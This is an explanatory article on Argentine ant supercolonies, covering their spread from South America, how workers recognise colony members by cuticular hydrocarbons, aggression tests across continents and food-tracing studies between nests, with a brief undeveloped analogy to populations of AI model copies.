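# Argentine ant supercolonies: cooperation across millions of nests, and what it suggests about populations of AI copies

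## What is an ant supercolony?

An ant supercolony is a colony spread across very many nests. Its ants do not fight one another but are strongly hostile to ants from other colonies. Only a few ant species form supercolonies. The best studied is the Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*), a brown ant two to three millimetres long. It is native to subtropical South America, and human trade has carried it to every continent except Antarctica. *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* (Angulo, Guénard and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which ants from the major supercolonies of Europe, California, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Hawaii did not attack one another when they met. Many biologists therefore treat these populations as parts of a single society.

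A society of that size can be compared to a large population of AI copies, which are running instances of one AI model that share the same learned parameters. It matters for this comparison that ants in a supercolony are not clones of one another and that they attack ants of the same species from other supercolonies.

### The ordinary ant colony

In *A multi-level look at the social evolution of ant supercolonies*, an interview by Gibson and Krapf, the biologist Heikki Helanterä contrasts supercolonies with the ant colony most people picture, which has one nest and one queen, and whose workers defend a territory against the neighbours. In that familiar kind of colony, the queen lays the eggs. The workers are her wingless daughters, which ordinarily do not breed. They gather food, tend the brood (eggs, larvae and pupae) and fight. Males do little besides mate.

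In most ant species, winged males and females fly to a gathering where they mate, and the mated queens then start new colonies (Heller 2006). A young queen's colony is therefore a separate family from her mother's and may compete with it.

But in at least 166 ant species, a single colony occupies several nests, according to *Inferring polydomy* (Ellis, Procter and colleagues, 2016), a review of methods for finding where one colony ends and the next begins.

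### How Argentine ants live and spread

The Argentine ant differs from the textbook colony at nearly every stage of its life cycle. A nest holds many queens, though a few lay almost all the eggs. In late spring the workers kill up to 90% of the colony's mature queens, which probably allows new queens to replace them. Mature queens give off pheromones (chemical signals) that lead workers to attack larvae developing into new queens, so when most of the old queens are dead, the signal weakens and more of those larvae survive. The young queens emerge after the males, mate within hours inside the nest where they grew up, and begin laying within a few days. Angulo and colleagues base this account on introduced populations. Biologists have done little work on the species' reproduction in South America, where it may differ.

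Young queens do not fly away, so all their offspring add to the colony in which the queens were born. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, traces the size of the colonies to this. New nests form by budding, in which some workers and queens leave an old nest and walk to a new site nearby. They keep the odour by which members of the colony recognise one another, so the new nest belongs to the old colony. The number of nests falls in the cold months, when the ants withdraw into winter quarters, and rises when it is warm and they spread out again. The ants dig little and mostly take over sheltered cavities with suitable warmth and moisture, which they leave when conditions change.

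Budding spreads a colony only as far as ants can walk. Longer jumps depend on people, who unknowingly carry queens and workers in cargo. A group that survives the trip keeps the identity of its original colony. Moffett suggests that a truly new Argentine ant colony may never arise unless two isolated parts of a colony change so much genetically that their ants would fight if they met again.

### Nest, colony and supercolony

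A nest is one physical dwelling with its workers, queens and brood. A colony is all the ants that accept one another as members, whether they live in one nest or many. A supercolony is a colony with a very large number of separate nests, whose ants don't fight one another but are strongly hostile to outsiders. Biologists call a population unicolonial if its ants mix freely among nests over a large area without colony borders, and multicolonial if neighbouring colonies are distinct and hostile, as in most ants. The word unicolonial can be misleading, because a unicolonial species usually has several supercolonies that fight where they meet. Moffett therefore applies it to any species that can form supercolonies, and he knows of no ant species that lacks colony distinctions entirely.

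Supercolonies evolved separately in several groups of ants. Helanterä (2022), in *Supercolonies of ants*, finds the same features in all of them: spread by budding, many nests with traffic between them, mating close to home, and many queens.

Authors often treat these categories as points on a continuum, because colony size and hostility both vary by degree. Argentine ants alone span this continuum, and any dividing line is partly a matter of choice. In the native range, according to Angulo and colleagues, their supercolonies extend between 50 metres and 6 kilometres. Overseas they reach hundreds or thousands of kilometres, including about 6,000 in Europe, but the introduced ants in the southeastern United States live in relatively small colonies. When researchers have put together ants from different nests of an introduced population, some have seen no aggression and others mild aggression.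 In some trials, the ants groomed and inspected one another more than usual.

Moffett would reserve the word supercolony for colonies that have reached at least a million ants and can keep growing as long as they find suitable ground and no well-matched competitor. Argentine ant colonies grow this way, whereas most ant species have a typical adult colony size. Few other animal societies reach a million members. Jes Pedersen and colleagues had earlier defined a supercolony as a colony with so many nests that ants in distant ones cannot cooperate directly. Moffett objects that ants recognise fellow members by odour and need never have met, so the possibility of contact has no clear bearing on membership.

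Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what counts as a colony. Deborah Gordon and her coauthors, who study Argentine ants at the Jasper Ridge reserve in California, counted nests as one colony only if trails connected them, and Gordon has denied that any functional supercolony exists. AntWiki, an online reference work on ants, reproduces a definition by Kennedy and colleagues under which a supercolony is a network of "functionally integrated" nests that exchange workers, brood, queens and resources, so mutual tolerance alone would not be enough.

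Moffett concedes that the argument is partly semantic, but it also involves a question of fact. If a colony is the set of ants that accept one another, an experimenter can test membership by putting two ants in a dish, however far apart their nests are. If a colony is the set of ants that share food and work, the experimenter has to look for traffic between nests, and two nests 500 kilometres apart will not count as one colony even if their ants meet peacefully. Both methods can misjudge a colony's size. Ellis and colleagues point out that aggression trials can make a colony look larger than it is when the ants have little inclination to fight, for instance because of the season. Tracing marked food can make it look smaller if the researcher marks too little. Most work on Argentine ants defines a colony by acceptance, and so does not claim that distant nests do anything for one another.

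### The spread from South America

The Argentine ant is native to the basin of the Paraná River and its tributaries, the Paraguay and the Uruguay. This range includes northern Argentina, southern Brazil, Paraguay, Uruguay and eastern Bolivia, but most records come from a narrow strip along the rivers. Moffett supposes that before people moved the ants, groups of them travelled mostly on debris that floated across the floodplains.

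Wetterer, Wild and colleagues (2009), in *Worldwide spread of the Argentine ant, Linepithema humile*, mapped the species at more than 2,100 sites and looked for the earliest record in each country, island or US state. The oldest specimen they found comes from the Atlantic island of Madeira. A collector took it between 1847 and 1858, before anyone collected the Argentine specimens on which the scientific description of the species rests. Madeira was then a hub of the sea trade between Portugal and South America, and Wetterer and colleagues think the ant may have entered the Mediterranean region by that route. Their earliest records for some of the main regions are these:

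| Place | Earliest known record |
|---|---|
| Madeira | by 1858 |
| Portugal | 1890 |
| Louisiana | 1891 |
| South Africa | 1893 |
| Italy | 1902 |
| California | 1905 |
| France | about 1906 |
| Spain | 1916 |
| Hawaii | 1916 |
| Australia | about 1931 |
| New Zealand | 1990 |
| Japan | 1993 |

These dates are when people recorded the ant, so it may have arrived earlier. Sources also differ on some dates. For example, Angulo and colleagues date its detection in Australia to 1939.

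The Argentine ant now lives outdoors in 40 countries beyond its native range, and in another 19 it has been found only inside buildings or in quarantine inspections. It does best in Mediterranean and subtropical climates, since it needs moisture and cannot survive temperatures much above 38 to 40 °C. Heated buildings let it live in colder places, and Wetterer and colleagues mention a population in two apartments in Sandnes, Norway. The ant is still spreading, with detections in South Korea in 2019 and on the island of Réunion in 2023. Hayasaka, Kato and colleagues studied a population found in 2021 in an inland city area of Japan, far from the ports where the species usually arrives (*Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony*, 2023).

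### Genetic terms

Much of what biologists know about this history comes from DNA. An allele is a variant of a gene or any other stretch of DNA. A neutral marker is a stretch of DNA whose alleles, as far as biologists know, do not affect survival, so their frequencies reflect descent and migration more than natural selection. Microsatellites, which are short sequences repeated a variable number of times, are a common kind of neutral marker. A population goes through a bottleneck when it descends from only a few founders and loses genetic diversity, including any alleles that none of the founders carried.

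Differentiation between populations is how much their allele frequencies differ. Its usual measure, F<sub>ST</sub>, is 0 when the populations have identical frequencies and 1 when each has only a single allele and no two share it. Ellis and colleagues warn that differentiation builds up slowly, so two nests can be genetically alike and still belong to different colonies. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are genetically than two drawn at random from a stated reference population, so its value depends on which population the researcher chooses.

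In *The worldwide expansion of the Argentine ant* (2010), Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues reconstructed the introductions by comparing 13 microsatellites and three mitochondrial genes in 25 native and 14 introduced supercolonies. Ants inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, and those in one supercolony generally all carry the same version, so a match between an overseas population and another supercolony points to a common source. The results implied at least seven separate foundings from the native range. They also suggested that each introduced supercolony came from a single source supercolony, and that one of these sources gave rise to many of the populations now spread across the world.

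### How many ants?

Published figures for the size of a supercolony differ enormously. Helanterä writes that the largest have several million individuals and thousands of nests. Moffett writes that some invasive supercolonies of the Argentine ant have billions of workers and queens. He adds that the Californian part of the Large Supercolony, the most widespread one, "might contain a trillion individuals", citing his own 2010 book.

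Nobody has counted all the ants in a supercolony, and the counts that exist are local. Angulo and colleagues cite observations from California in which more than 250,000 workers a day foraged on each tree of a citrus orchard, and nearly 300,000 visited urban bait stations each night. Estimating a total from such counts requires multiplying a local density by an area, and both are uncertain. The ants live in patches, so the density in an irrigated orchard is a poor guide to the density on a dry hillside a kilometre away.

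Moffett's billions of ants live on hundreds of square kilometres, or roughly ten ants per square metre. At that density, a trillion ants would need about 100,000 square kilometres, close to a quarter of California. Fitting them on a tenth of that area would require ten times the density. Either may be possible, but the trillion is an extrapolation that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and even the billions are estimates. The evidence for the extent of a supercolony is much better, because researchers can collect ants at distant sites and observe whether they fight.

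## How does an Argentine ant tell a colony member from an outsider?

Argentine ants recognise members of their colony by the odour of a mixture of waxy compounds on the body. A worker that meets another ant touches it with its antennae, compares the other ant's odour (the label) with a standard it has learned for its own colony (the template), and may attack if the two differ too much. Biologists call this nestmate recognition, even when the two ants come from different nests.

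### The odour and the antennae

The compounds are cuticular hydrocarbons, chains of carbon and hydrogen atoms in the wax on an insect's outer skin, or cuticle. Some are plain straight chains, while others have a double bond or one to three methyl groups, which are side branches with a single carbon atom. Whyte, Sandidge and colleagues (2023), in *The role of body size and cuticular hydrocarbons in the desiccation resistance*, identified 72 of these compounds on Argentine ants from eight sites in California. All but nine occurred at every site, so the ants differed mainly in how much of each compound they carried. Probably only a small part of the mixture matters for recognition, and most of the evidence concerns methyl-branched compounds.

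Ants also transfer hydrocarbons to each other when they groom, pass liquid food from mouth to mouth or touch. This evens out individual differences and gives the colony a common odour. Ants in nests hundreds of kilometres apart cannot mix their odours this way, so if they smell alike, there must be another reason, such as shared genes or a similar diet.

These hydrocarbons are so heavy that they hardly evaporate, so an ant generally has to touch another ant with its antennae, or come very close, to recognise it, according to the review *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*. Inside the antenna, binding proteins carry the hydrocarbons to odorant receptors, which are protein complexes on nerve cells. When one part of a complex binds the particular chemicals it responds to, a second part, which is the same in every complex, opens an ion channel, which activates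 the nerve cell.

The Argentine ant has about 365 odorant receptor genes. Biologists suspect that the receptors that detect the label are among the 136 nine-exon receptors, named for the nine coding segments in each gene. In *Comparative transcriptomics and phylostratigraphy of Argentine ant odorant receptors*, Dittmann, Buczkowski and colleagues (2024) measured gene activity in workers' antennae, heads, thoraxes and legs to narrow the search. They could trace 358 of the receptor genes. Of these, 125 were more active in the antennae than in any of the other tissues, including 45 from the nine-exon group.

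This is a list of candidates, and nobody has yet shown which receptors respond to the Argentine ant's label. Dittmann and colleagues also found 338 proteins that occur in the Argentine ant but in none of the other species they compared. None was an odorant receptor, so there is no sign that supercolonies depend on a new kind of receptor.

### Template and threshold

Biologists believe that a worker learns its colony's odour after it emerges from the pupa, but they disagree about where the nervous system stores this information. Some think the brain stores it as a memory that links odours to experiences such as grooming or being bitten. Others think the antennae, or the first relay station behind them, stop responding to odours that are always present, so only unfamiliar ones cause a reaction.

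Bey, Alex and colleagues (2026) found some support for the second view in a leaf-cutting ant (*Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile in Acromyrmex echinatior*). They exposed small groups of workers for three days to hydrocarbons from a foreign colony of the same species, hydrocarbons from a related species, or solvent alone. Workers exposed to the related species' odour afterwards opened their mandibles at it for less time than workers exposed only to solvent. The result for foreign ants of their own species was inconclusive because it varied between colonies.

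The team also compared the antennae of ants from two of the colonies. In the control groups, 52 of 435 receptor genes differed in activity between the colonies. After both colonies had lived with the same foreign odour, only six or seven differed, so the antennae had adjusted to the odours around them. But the experiment compared only two colonies and measured only gene activity, so it does not show that these adjustments are the template.

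Templates can also change in adult ants. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* describes a 2026 study in which clonal raider ants came to tolerate outsiders after repeated exposure but kept an intrinsic recognition of their kin. Experience can also make ants more hostile. Cosmos' *Biologists antagonised ants and found out they can hold grudges* describes a University of Freiburg study in which black garden ants became more aggressive after meeting ants from another colony for one minute a day on five consecutive days. The study, *Ants hold a grudge*, concludes that ants learn the labels of friends and enemies during such brief encounters. Workers of one colony may therefore have somewhat different templates, depending on which ants they have met. These studies did not test Argentine ants, so it is less certain how far their templates can change in adulthood.

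No two ants smell exactly alike, so a worker that attacked at the slightest mismatch would attack its own colony. Biologists therefore suppose that a worker accepts another ant if the mismatch is below some threshold, and recoils, threatens or bites if it is above. The amount of hydrocarbon also matters. In *Chemical Discrimination and Aggressiveness via Cuticular Hydrocarbons in a Supercolony-Forming Ant*, researchers offered workers of the wood ant *Formica yessensis* glass beads coated with hydrocarbons from various nests and from another ant species. More workers bit as the dose rose, and the researchers defined the threshold as the dose that produced half the maximum response. Argentine ants, by contrast, do not attack a colony member that carries an extra-large dose of their own colony's mixture.

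### Evidence that hydrocarbons trigger attacks

When researchers put ants from two nests together, they usually score the behaviour on a scale from ignoring or touching to prolonged fighting. This aggression test can show that two colonies are enemies, but to find out whether hydrocarbons are the cause, researchers have to change only the hydrocarbons.

Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009), in *The scent of supercolonies*, did this with seven synthetic methyl-branched hydrocarbons, each with a main chain of 35 or 37 carbon atoms. They chose five because the amounts differed between mutually hostile supercolonies, and the other two because they were similar in structure and easy to make. They mixed the synthetic compounds with natural hydrocarbons from the ants' own colony, coated the inside of a vial with the mixture and shook live workers in it. This raised the amount of the added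 compound on an ant two- to sevenfold, within the range of natural variation. Each treated worker then spent five minutes in a dish with ten members of its own colony.

The researchers ran 1,950 of these tests on ants from five Californian supercolonies, including the Large Supercolony. Workers attacked colony members carrying the synthetic compounds more often than controls. The controls received the same treatment with either their own colony's hydrocarbons alone or those hydrocarbons plus a straight-chain compound that the researchers had not found on Argentine ants. The straight-chain compound had no effect even at five times the usual dose, so the attacks were not a reaction to rough handling or to new chemicals in general.

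The response to a given compound also differed between supercolonies. Brandt and colleagues point out that if the treatment had merely made the ants smell like prey, every colony should have reacted the same way. Using five times the dose of one compound increased attacks in one of the two supercolonies tested this way but not in the other, perhaps because ants from the two supercolonies naturally carry different amounts of it. A mixture of five synthetic compounds provoked more attacks in all five supercolonies.

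This is the best evidence that hydrocarbons are part of the label, because the researchers changed the odour and behaviour changed as a result. They made colony members smell foreign, but did not test whether workers would accept outsiders given the colony's odour. They think the ants probably use other hydrocarbons too.

Studies of natural differences between nests support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Mothapo and Wossler (2011), in *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, collected three nests at each of eight sites in the Western Cape of South Africa. They paired single workers in vials for ten minutes, ten times for each pair of nests, and the observer did not know which nests the ants came from. Ants from one nest, Elim 3, fought ants from the other sites in six to nine of every ten tests, and also fought ants from the other two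 nests at Elim. Ants from the remaining sites fought one another in at most two tests out of ten. But ants from a second Elim nest fought those from some other sites in three or four tests out of ten, even though Mothapo and Wossler assign that nest to the main South African supercolony.

The researchers then measured 40 compounds on the ants' bodies. Four of them show how Elim 3 differed:

| Compound | Share of the mixture in Elim 3 | Range of average shares elsewhere |
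|---|---|---|
| Tetratriacontane | 0.3% | 4.0–8.3% |
| Heptatriacontane | 0.1% | 0.3–1.8% |
| First unidentified compound | 6.5% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Second unidentified compound | 7.8% | 1.0–1.6% |

A statistical classification based on the whole mixture correctly grouped every Elim 3 sample, but only 57% of samples overall. Mothapo and Wossler take their results as support for the idea that ants fight more when their hydrocarbons are less alike. But they did not calculate a correlation between chemical distance and fighting, and the chemical contrast depends on one nest, which probably also differed genetically from the others.

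Some differences in odour evidently don't lead to fights. One branched compound, 13-methylhentriacontane, made up about 13% of the mixture on ants from Porterville and Bredasdorp but less than 4% everywhere else. Its share was only 0.5% on ants from Bellville, yet they and the Porterville ants did not fight in any of their ten tests. The overall difference between two mixtures can therefore be misleading if it comes from compounds that the ants don't use to recognise colony members.

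*Societies Drifting Apart?*, a study of six supercolonies of the yellow crazy ant, another invasive species, reports a correlation of 0.72 between chemical distance and aggression. The researchers measured chemical distance with the Bray–Curtis index, which adds up the differences between two mixtures, compound by compound, and divides the sum by the total amount in both. It is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with nothing in common. Aggression also fell as relatedness rose (a correlation of −0.68), and more closely related supercolonies were chemically more alike. Because genes and odour vary together, these correlations can't show which of them the ants respond to. The experiment with synthetic hydrocarbons separates the two effects, because it changed the ants' odour without changing their genes.

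### Is the label inherited or does it come from food?

Argentine ants that are chemically similar tend to be genetically similar, which suggests that much of the label is inherited. But ants also pick up hydrocarbons from what they eat and touch, and this can lead members of the same colony to fight. Liang and Silverman reported in 2000 that laboratory colonies fed on German or brown-banded cockroaches for 56 days began fighting ants from their original nests. In a later experiment, workers that had eaten brown-banded cockroaches were attacked by their own colony within minutes. The other insects tested, including German cockroaches, did not cause this immediate reaction. According to Moffett, contact with a brown-banded cockroach can be enough to provoke an attack.

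Deborah Gordon concluded from such results that whether Argentine ants fight depends on how similar their food is. Moffett rejects this, arguing that researchers have to judge environmental effects under the conditions a species actually lives in, and that ants from different supercolonies keep killing each other after months on identical food.

van Wilgenburg, Mariotta and Tsutsui (2022), in *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, put the matter to a test. If diet supplies the label, ants of one supercolony should become hostile when they eat different food, and ants of hostile supercolonies should become peaceful when they eat the same food. The researchers chose 32 nest sites of the Large Supercolony on a university campus in Irvine, California. For four weeks they gave each site small extra rations of fruit flies, German cockroaches, crickets or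 cooked egg. They then tested the ants against laboratory stocks from the same supercolony and from a rival one, on a scale from 1 (touching) to 4 (fighting).

In the field, average aggression scores stayed below 1.6 against ants from the same supercolony and above 3.8 against ants from the rival one, whatever the ants ate. Hydrocarbons from their prey did not show up on the ants.

The researchers repeated the experiment in the laboratory, where the food made up far more of the ants' diet. On the ants that ate those insects, 11 of the 12 main cockroach hydrocarbons and 4 of the 10 main cricket hydrocarbons increased, but ants from the same supercolony still did not fight. Ants fed on crickets, which the rival stock also ate, became slightly less aggressive towards that rival. Their average score fell from 3.38 to 3.10, and many encounters still ended in injury or death. The results table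 lists a larger drop for ants fed on egg, from 3.78 to 2.40, but marks it as not statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with the small spread of the scores, and one of the figures may be a misprint. If the drop is real, diet has more influence in the laboratory than the paper's conclusion suggests.

The field experiment is good evidence that ordinary differences in diet do not change colony borders. However, the researchers did not observe whether the ants ate the food, and they left out the brown-banded cockroach because its effect seems to be peculiar to that species. No one in these experiments tested what happens to wild nests that regularly eat this cockroach.

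This gap matters little for the origin of supercolonies, because the cockroach effect splits colonies, and the origin of supercolonies requires something that unites them. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues interpret the effect as contamination, in which workers mistake colony members smeared with cockroach hydrocarbons for intruders. Other laboratory evidence also counts against a large role for food. Suarez and colleagues kept ants from several mutually hostile Californian supercolonies on the same diet for a year, and the colonies did not become more tolerant of one another.

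Current evidence suggests that the parts of the label that distinguish supercolonies are mostly inherited, and that the ants learn the template they compare it with.

### Protection against drying out

The wax layer also keeps water in, which biologists assume was its first function. Small animals dry out easily because they have a large surface for their volume, and Argentine ants dry out more easily than many of the native ants of southern California. Straight-chain hydrocarbons melt at temperatures 20 to 50 °C higher than branched ones with the same chain length, so they should make a better seal. Most of the known recognition compounds are branched, so natural selection for waterproofing might alter the label, separately from any selection against rare labels.

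To look for this conflict, Whyte and colleagues kept about 20 workers in each of 240 tubes, at three levels of humidity. In the two drier treatments every ant was dead within 58 hours, while only 9% died in moist air. The amounts of 21 of the 72 hydrocarbons helped predict how long ants lived in the driest tubes. Ants with more of these compounds mostly died sooner, although a waterproof coating would be expected to prolong survival. None of the 21 was among the compounds that Brandt and colleagues had linked to recognition. Body size predicted survival better, and the ants of the Large Supercolony, which were generally bigger, survived longest.

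So selection probably acts on the wax layer as a whole, but the study gives no evidence that selection changes the recognition compounds. Whyte and colleagues suggest that the differences in odour between Californian supercolonies are large enough to keep the colonies apart but too small to affect waterproofing. They add that a week in the laboratory before the tests may have weakened any adjustment the ants had made to their home climate.

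### Anonymous societies

An Argentine ant can use its template to tell whether another ant belongs to the colony, but not which individual it has met. Moffett calls such societies anonymous, because their members recognise one another by shared cues and need not know each other as individuals. He contrasts them with individual recognition societies, such as those of chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins, in which every member must remember every other member.

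The difference affects how large a society can become. In a group of *n* animals that all know one another, each must remember *n* − 1 others, so larger groups require more memory. Moffett puts the usual maximum for such societies at about 100 members. The largest nonhuman vertebrate societies he mentions are those of naked mole-rats, which reach at least 295 members and have a colony odour as well as individual recognition. An ant needs only one template, whether its colony has a thousand members or a billion. Modern human societies are also anonymous in Moffett's sense, since people accept as fellow members many people they have never met.

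Ants recognise colony members by a shared odour rather than as individuals, so an ant with the right odour gets in whether or not it does any work. Some parasites of social insects exploit this by imitating the odour of their hosts. A colony can use odour to keep out ants that smell foreign, but not to single out a member that takes food and contributes nothing.

The recognition system therefore sets no maximum number of ants, but it does require labels to stay similar enough, and templates compatible enough, for any two members to accept each other. Workers of the leaf-cutting ant *Atta laevigata* are sometimes briefly hostile to colony members from distant parts of the same enormous nest. Moffett considers a more extreme possibility, in which neighbours accept one another across a colony's whole range, but the odours of ants from opposite ends have diverged so much that they fight to the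 death if someone brings them together. He notes that Argentine ant supercolonies show no such gradual breakdown.

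## How far apart can nests be and still cooperate?

Argentine ants from nests on different continents tolerate one another, but researchers who traced food between nests could follow it for only tens of metres. How far cooperation reaches therefore depends on what the word means. It can mean that ants do not fight when they meet, or that a nest accepts an ant from elsewhere, which then works there like any other member. In the most demanding sense, nests exchange food, workers and information, so that one nest's success helps another. Most claims about the enormous size of supercolonies come only from tests of whether ants fight.

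### Tolerance along the European coast

The claim that a single supercolony extends 6,000 kilometres across southern Europe comes from *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002) by Giraud, Pedersen and Keller. In spring 2000, they collected about 5,000 workers from one nest in each of 33 populations between Italy and the Atlantic coast of Spain. The sites spanned 6,004 kilometres of coastline, so the direct distance between the ends is much shorter.

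In the laboratory, they put together one worker from each of two populations in a small vial for ten minutes and scored the most aggressive behaviour. The observer did not know which populations the ants came from. The scale ran from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as aggressive:

| Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ants touch but show no interest |
| 1 | One ant repeatedly taps the other with its antennae |
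| 2 | One or both ants retreat |
| 3 | An ant raises the rear of its body, ready to use its chemical defences |
| 4 | An ant bites, pulls or applies venom |
| 5 | The ants fight for a prolonged period, often with locked jaws |

Giraud and colleagues tested every pair of populations at least once, and ran three trials for pairs among 20 of the populations. They left one population out of the analysis because a heavy mite infection had changed its workers' behaviour. In 1,131 of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought vigorously or showed no hostility.

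The results divided the populations into two supercolonies. Three populations in eastern Spain formed the Catalonian supercolony, and all the others belonged to the main one. Ants from the same supercolony never fought. When ants from different supercolonies met, a worker died in 235 of 241 trials. Distance did not explain the difference. The Catalonian sites lie on the coast between parts of the main supercolony, so some ants that killed each other came from nests much closer together than some that ignored each other.

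The two groups might have differed because they lived in different surroundings. To check this, the researchers kept colonies under similar conditions and repeated the tests after 6 and 18 months. Argentine ant workers live for 4.8 months on average and 11.2 months at most, so every worker in the 18-month test had grown up in the laboratory. The ants fought to the death in all 30 trials between the supercolonies, while in 30 trials within a supercolony the average score was 1.17 and no ant was injured.

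This makes habitat and food unlikely causes of the hostility. Giraud and colleagues infer that recognition has a strong genetic basis, which fits other evidence that much of the colony odour is inherited. But the young workers grew up among older members of their own colony, so the rearing test alone cannot rule out differences that ants pass on by contact.

Ants that don't fight strangers may still have some ability to recognise them. Workers usually spend more time inspecting outsiders, so the researchers also counted how often the ants tapped each other with their antennae. Workers from different populations of the same supercolony tapped each other 9.14 times in ten minutes on average, compared with 9.38 times for workers from the same nest. The test had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.85 taps. The number of taps did not increase with distance.

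This is good evidence that the European ants treated distant colony members much like their neighbours, but the same may not be true everywhere. Moffett, citing research from Australia, describes a slight pause for inspection when ants from distant places meet. In some other ants, according to Ellis and colleagues, workers can distinguish their own nest from others without becoming aggressive.

The ants also did not need to be genetically identical to tolerate each other. Populations within the main supercolony differed noticeably at eight microsatellites (F<sub>ST</sub> = 0.12), but pairs that differed more were no more hostile and did not inspect each other more often.

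### Tests between continents

Sunamura, Espadaler and Sakamoto (2009) reported in *Intercontinental union of Argentine ants* that there was no hostility between ants from Japan's largest supercolony and ants from the large supercolonies in Europe and California. Scientific American (2009) covered the finding and quoted a comparison of this population's extent to that of human society.

Van Wilgenburg, Torres and Tsutsui (2010) later ran a broader set of tests, reported in *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony*. They brought live ants from nine sites to a quarantine laboratory in Berkeley, California. Six sites belonged to the largest known supercolonies of California, Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Hawaii. The other three were Stellenbosch in South Africa, a second site in Hawaii, and Lake Hodges in southern California, where a smaller rival of the Large Supercolony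 lives.

For each trial, the researchers put two workers in a dish for three minutes. They counted the trial as aggressive if the marked ant spread its jaws, recoiled, bit or grabbed the other. The table gives their results, with "California" standing for the Large Supercolony:

| Ants tested | Aggressive trials |
|---|---|
| California and Europe | 0 of 50 |
| California and Japan | 0 of 50 |
| California and New Zealand | 0 of 50 |
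| California and first Hawaiian site | 0 of 20 |
| California and Australia | 4 of 50 |
| Europe and Japan | 0 of 50 |
| Europe and first Hawaiian site | 0 of 20 |
| Europe and Australia | 5 of 50 |
| Japan and Australia | 0 of 50 |
| California and Lake Hodges | 42 of 50 |
| Europe and Lake Hodges | 47 of 50 |
| Japan and Lake Hodges | 45 of 50 |
| Australia and Lake Hodges | 38 of 45 |
| California and second Hawaiian site | 31 of 40 |
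| Europe and second Hawaiian site | 13 of 20 |
| First and second Hawaiian sites | 15 of 20 |
| California and South Africa | 20 of 50 |

In the first nine rows, only 9 of 390 trials were aggressive, and all nine involved Australian ants. Ants from California and Japan ignored each other, but ants from two sites on the same Hawaiian island were usually hostile, so the ants had not become peaceful towards all members of their species.

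These figures are not directly comparable with the European ones because Van Wilgenburg and her coauthors counted recoiling as aggression, whereas Giraud and colleagues counted retreat as peaceful. The broader definition of aggression makes its near absence between continents more convincing. But a three-minute trial could miss hostility that takes longer to develop, and an "aggressive" trial did not necessarily involve a serious fight.

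The South African result is also less clear than the rest, because only 40% of those trials were aggressive, compared with 84% between the Large Supercolony and Lake Hodges. The researchers classify the South African ants as a separate supercolony, and their analysis of the hydrocarbons and 13 microsatellites of 12 workers from each colony supports this. The mutually peaceful colonies were chemically and genetically similar, while the ants from South Africa, Lake Hodges and the second Hawaiian site differed from them and from one another. Across all pairs, aggression increased with both chemical and genetic distance.

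Van Wilgenburg and colleagues conclude that the peaceful populations probably descend from the same ancestral colony. Trade may also have helped keep them alike. New Zealand's border inspectors intercepted Argentine ants 37 times in 21 years, and any ants that got past them could have bred with the residents if the residents accepted them.

The claim that the ants form one intercontinental supercolony goes slightly beyond these tests. The shipments arrived at different times and some were small, so the researchers could not test every pair. For example, they tested the New Zealand ants only against Californian ones. They also used ants from only one place in each region, such as Marseille for Europe, so the claim about whole continents depends on regional surveys like the one by Giraud and colleagues. But none of the results suggests that tolerance declines steadily with distance.

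Biologists now use aggression tests to find out which supercolony a new population came from. For example, Hayasaka and colleagues tested ants from the inland Japanese population found in 2021 against ants from four supercolonies.

### Does a transported ant join in the work?

Two ants can ignore each other in a dish without cooperating, and none of the tests between populations followed an ant into a foreign nest to see whether it would care for the brood or collect food.

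Several biologists nevertheless describe transported ants as full members of the nests they are moved to. Moffett writes that a worker, queen or male carried between any two regions of the Large Supercolony merges with the local ants and joins their labour force. In Science News' *European Union for Ants* (2002), Neil Tsutsui, who had studied the Californian population, says that ants driven from San Diego to a colony in San Francisco behave as if they had always known the ants there. Moffett also cites experiments in which researchers moved ants to new sites, where the residents greatly outnumbered them. The newcomers survived only if they shared the residents' colony identity.

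In a preliminary test for *Nest connectivity and colony structure in unicolonial Argentine ants* (2008), Heller, Ingram and Gordon fed dyed sugar to one of four laboratory colonies of about 150 workers each. They then moved one dyed worker into each of the other three colonies. Workers there later contained the dye too, which is some direct evidence that a newcomer shares food. The test was meant to measure how long the dye stayed visible, and the researchers do not say how far apart the original nests were.

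Workers in a Californian nest would recognise an ant from Marseille as a member if both nests belonged to the same supercolony. It seems likely that the ant would then work there, but recognition alone doesn't show that it would. Even if it did, its labour would benefit the Californian nest, not the one in Marseille. The two nests could help each other only if there were traffic between them.

### Tracing food between nests

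Heller, Ingram and Gordon measured that traffic in northern California grassland at the Jasper Ridge reserve and in a wooded suburban patch near Stanford University. The Jasper Ridge ants belong to the Large Supercolony, so hostility between supercolonies could not have limited the traffic.

The researchers ran 15 trials at nine sites. In each trial, they put out sugar water with food dye and searched for nests up to 100 metres away in four directions. After 7 and 14 days, they collected about 100 ants from each nest in the sample and crushed them on filter paper. A bright stain meant that an ant had drunk at the bait, and a pale one meant that another ant had fed it.

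No dyed ants turned up more than 50 metres from the bait. On average, the farthest nest with dyed ants was 23 metres away. About 35% of the ants in nests within 2 metres of the bait carried dye, compared with 10% in the farthest nests the dye reached. The number of nests containing dyed ants rose only from 136 after 7 days to 142 after 14, so the food had evidently almost stopped spreading.

About 60% of the dyed ants had drunk at the bait, and every nest with dyed ants contained some of these workers. The share of pale stains did not clearly increase with distance, as it should have if ants had mainly relayed the food from nest to nest. Much of the food probably reached the farther nests inside workers that had walked from the bait.

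The dye also spread along the ants' trails. At the wooded site, the researchers mapped nests and trails every month for almost three years. A path could include several trails, each joining one nest to the next. The longest path they measured was 43 metres, although some trails disappeared into cracks in the soil. When they put out dyed food at the site, they found dyed ants in 88% of the nests connected by trails to the nest nearest the bait, and in none of the others.

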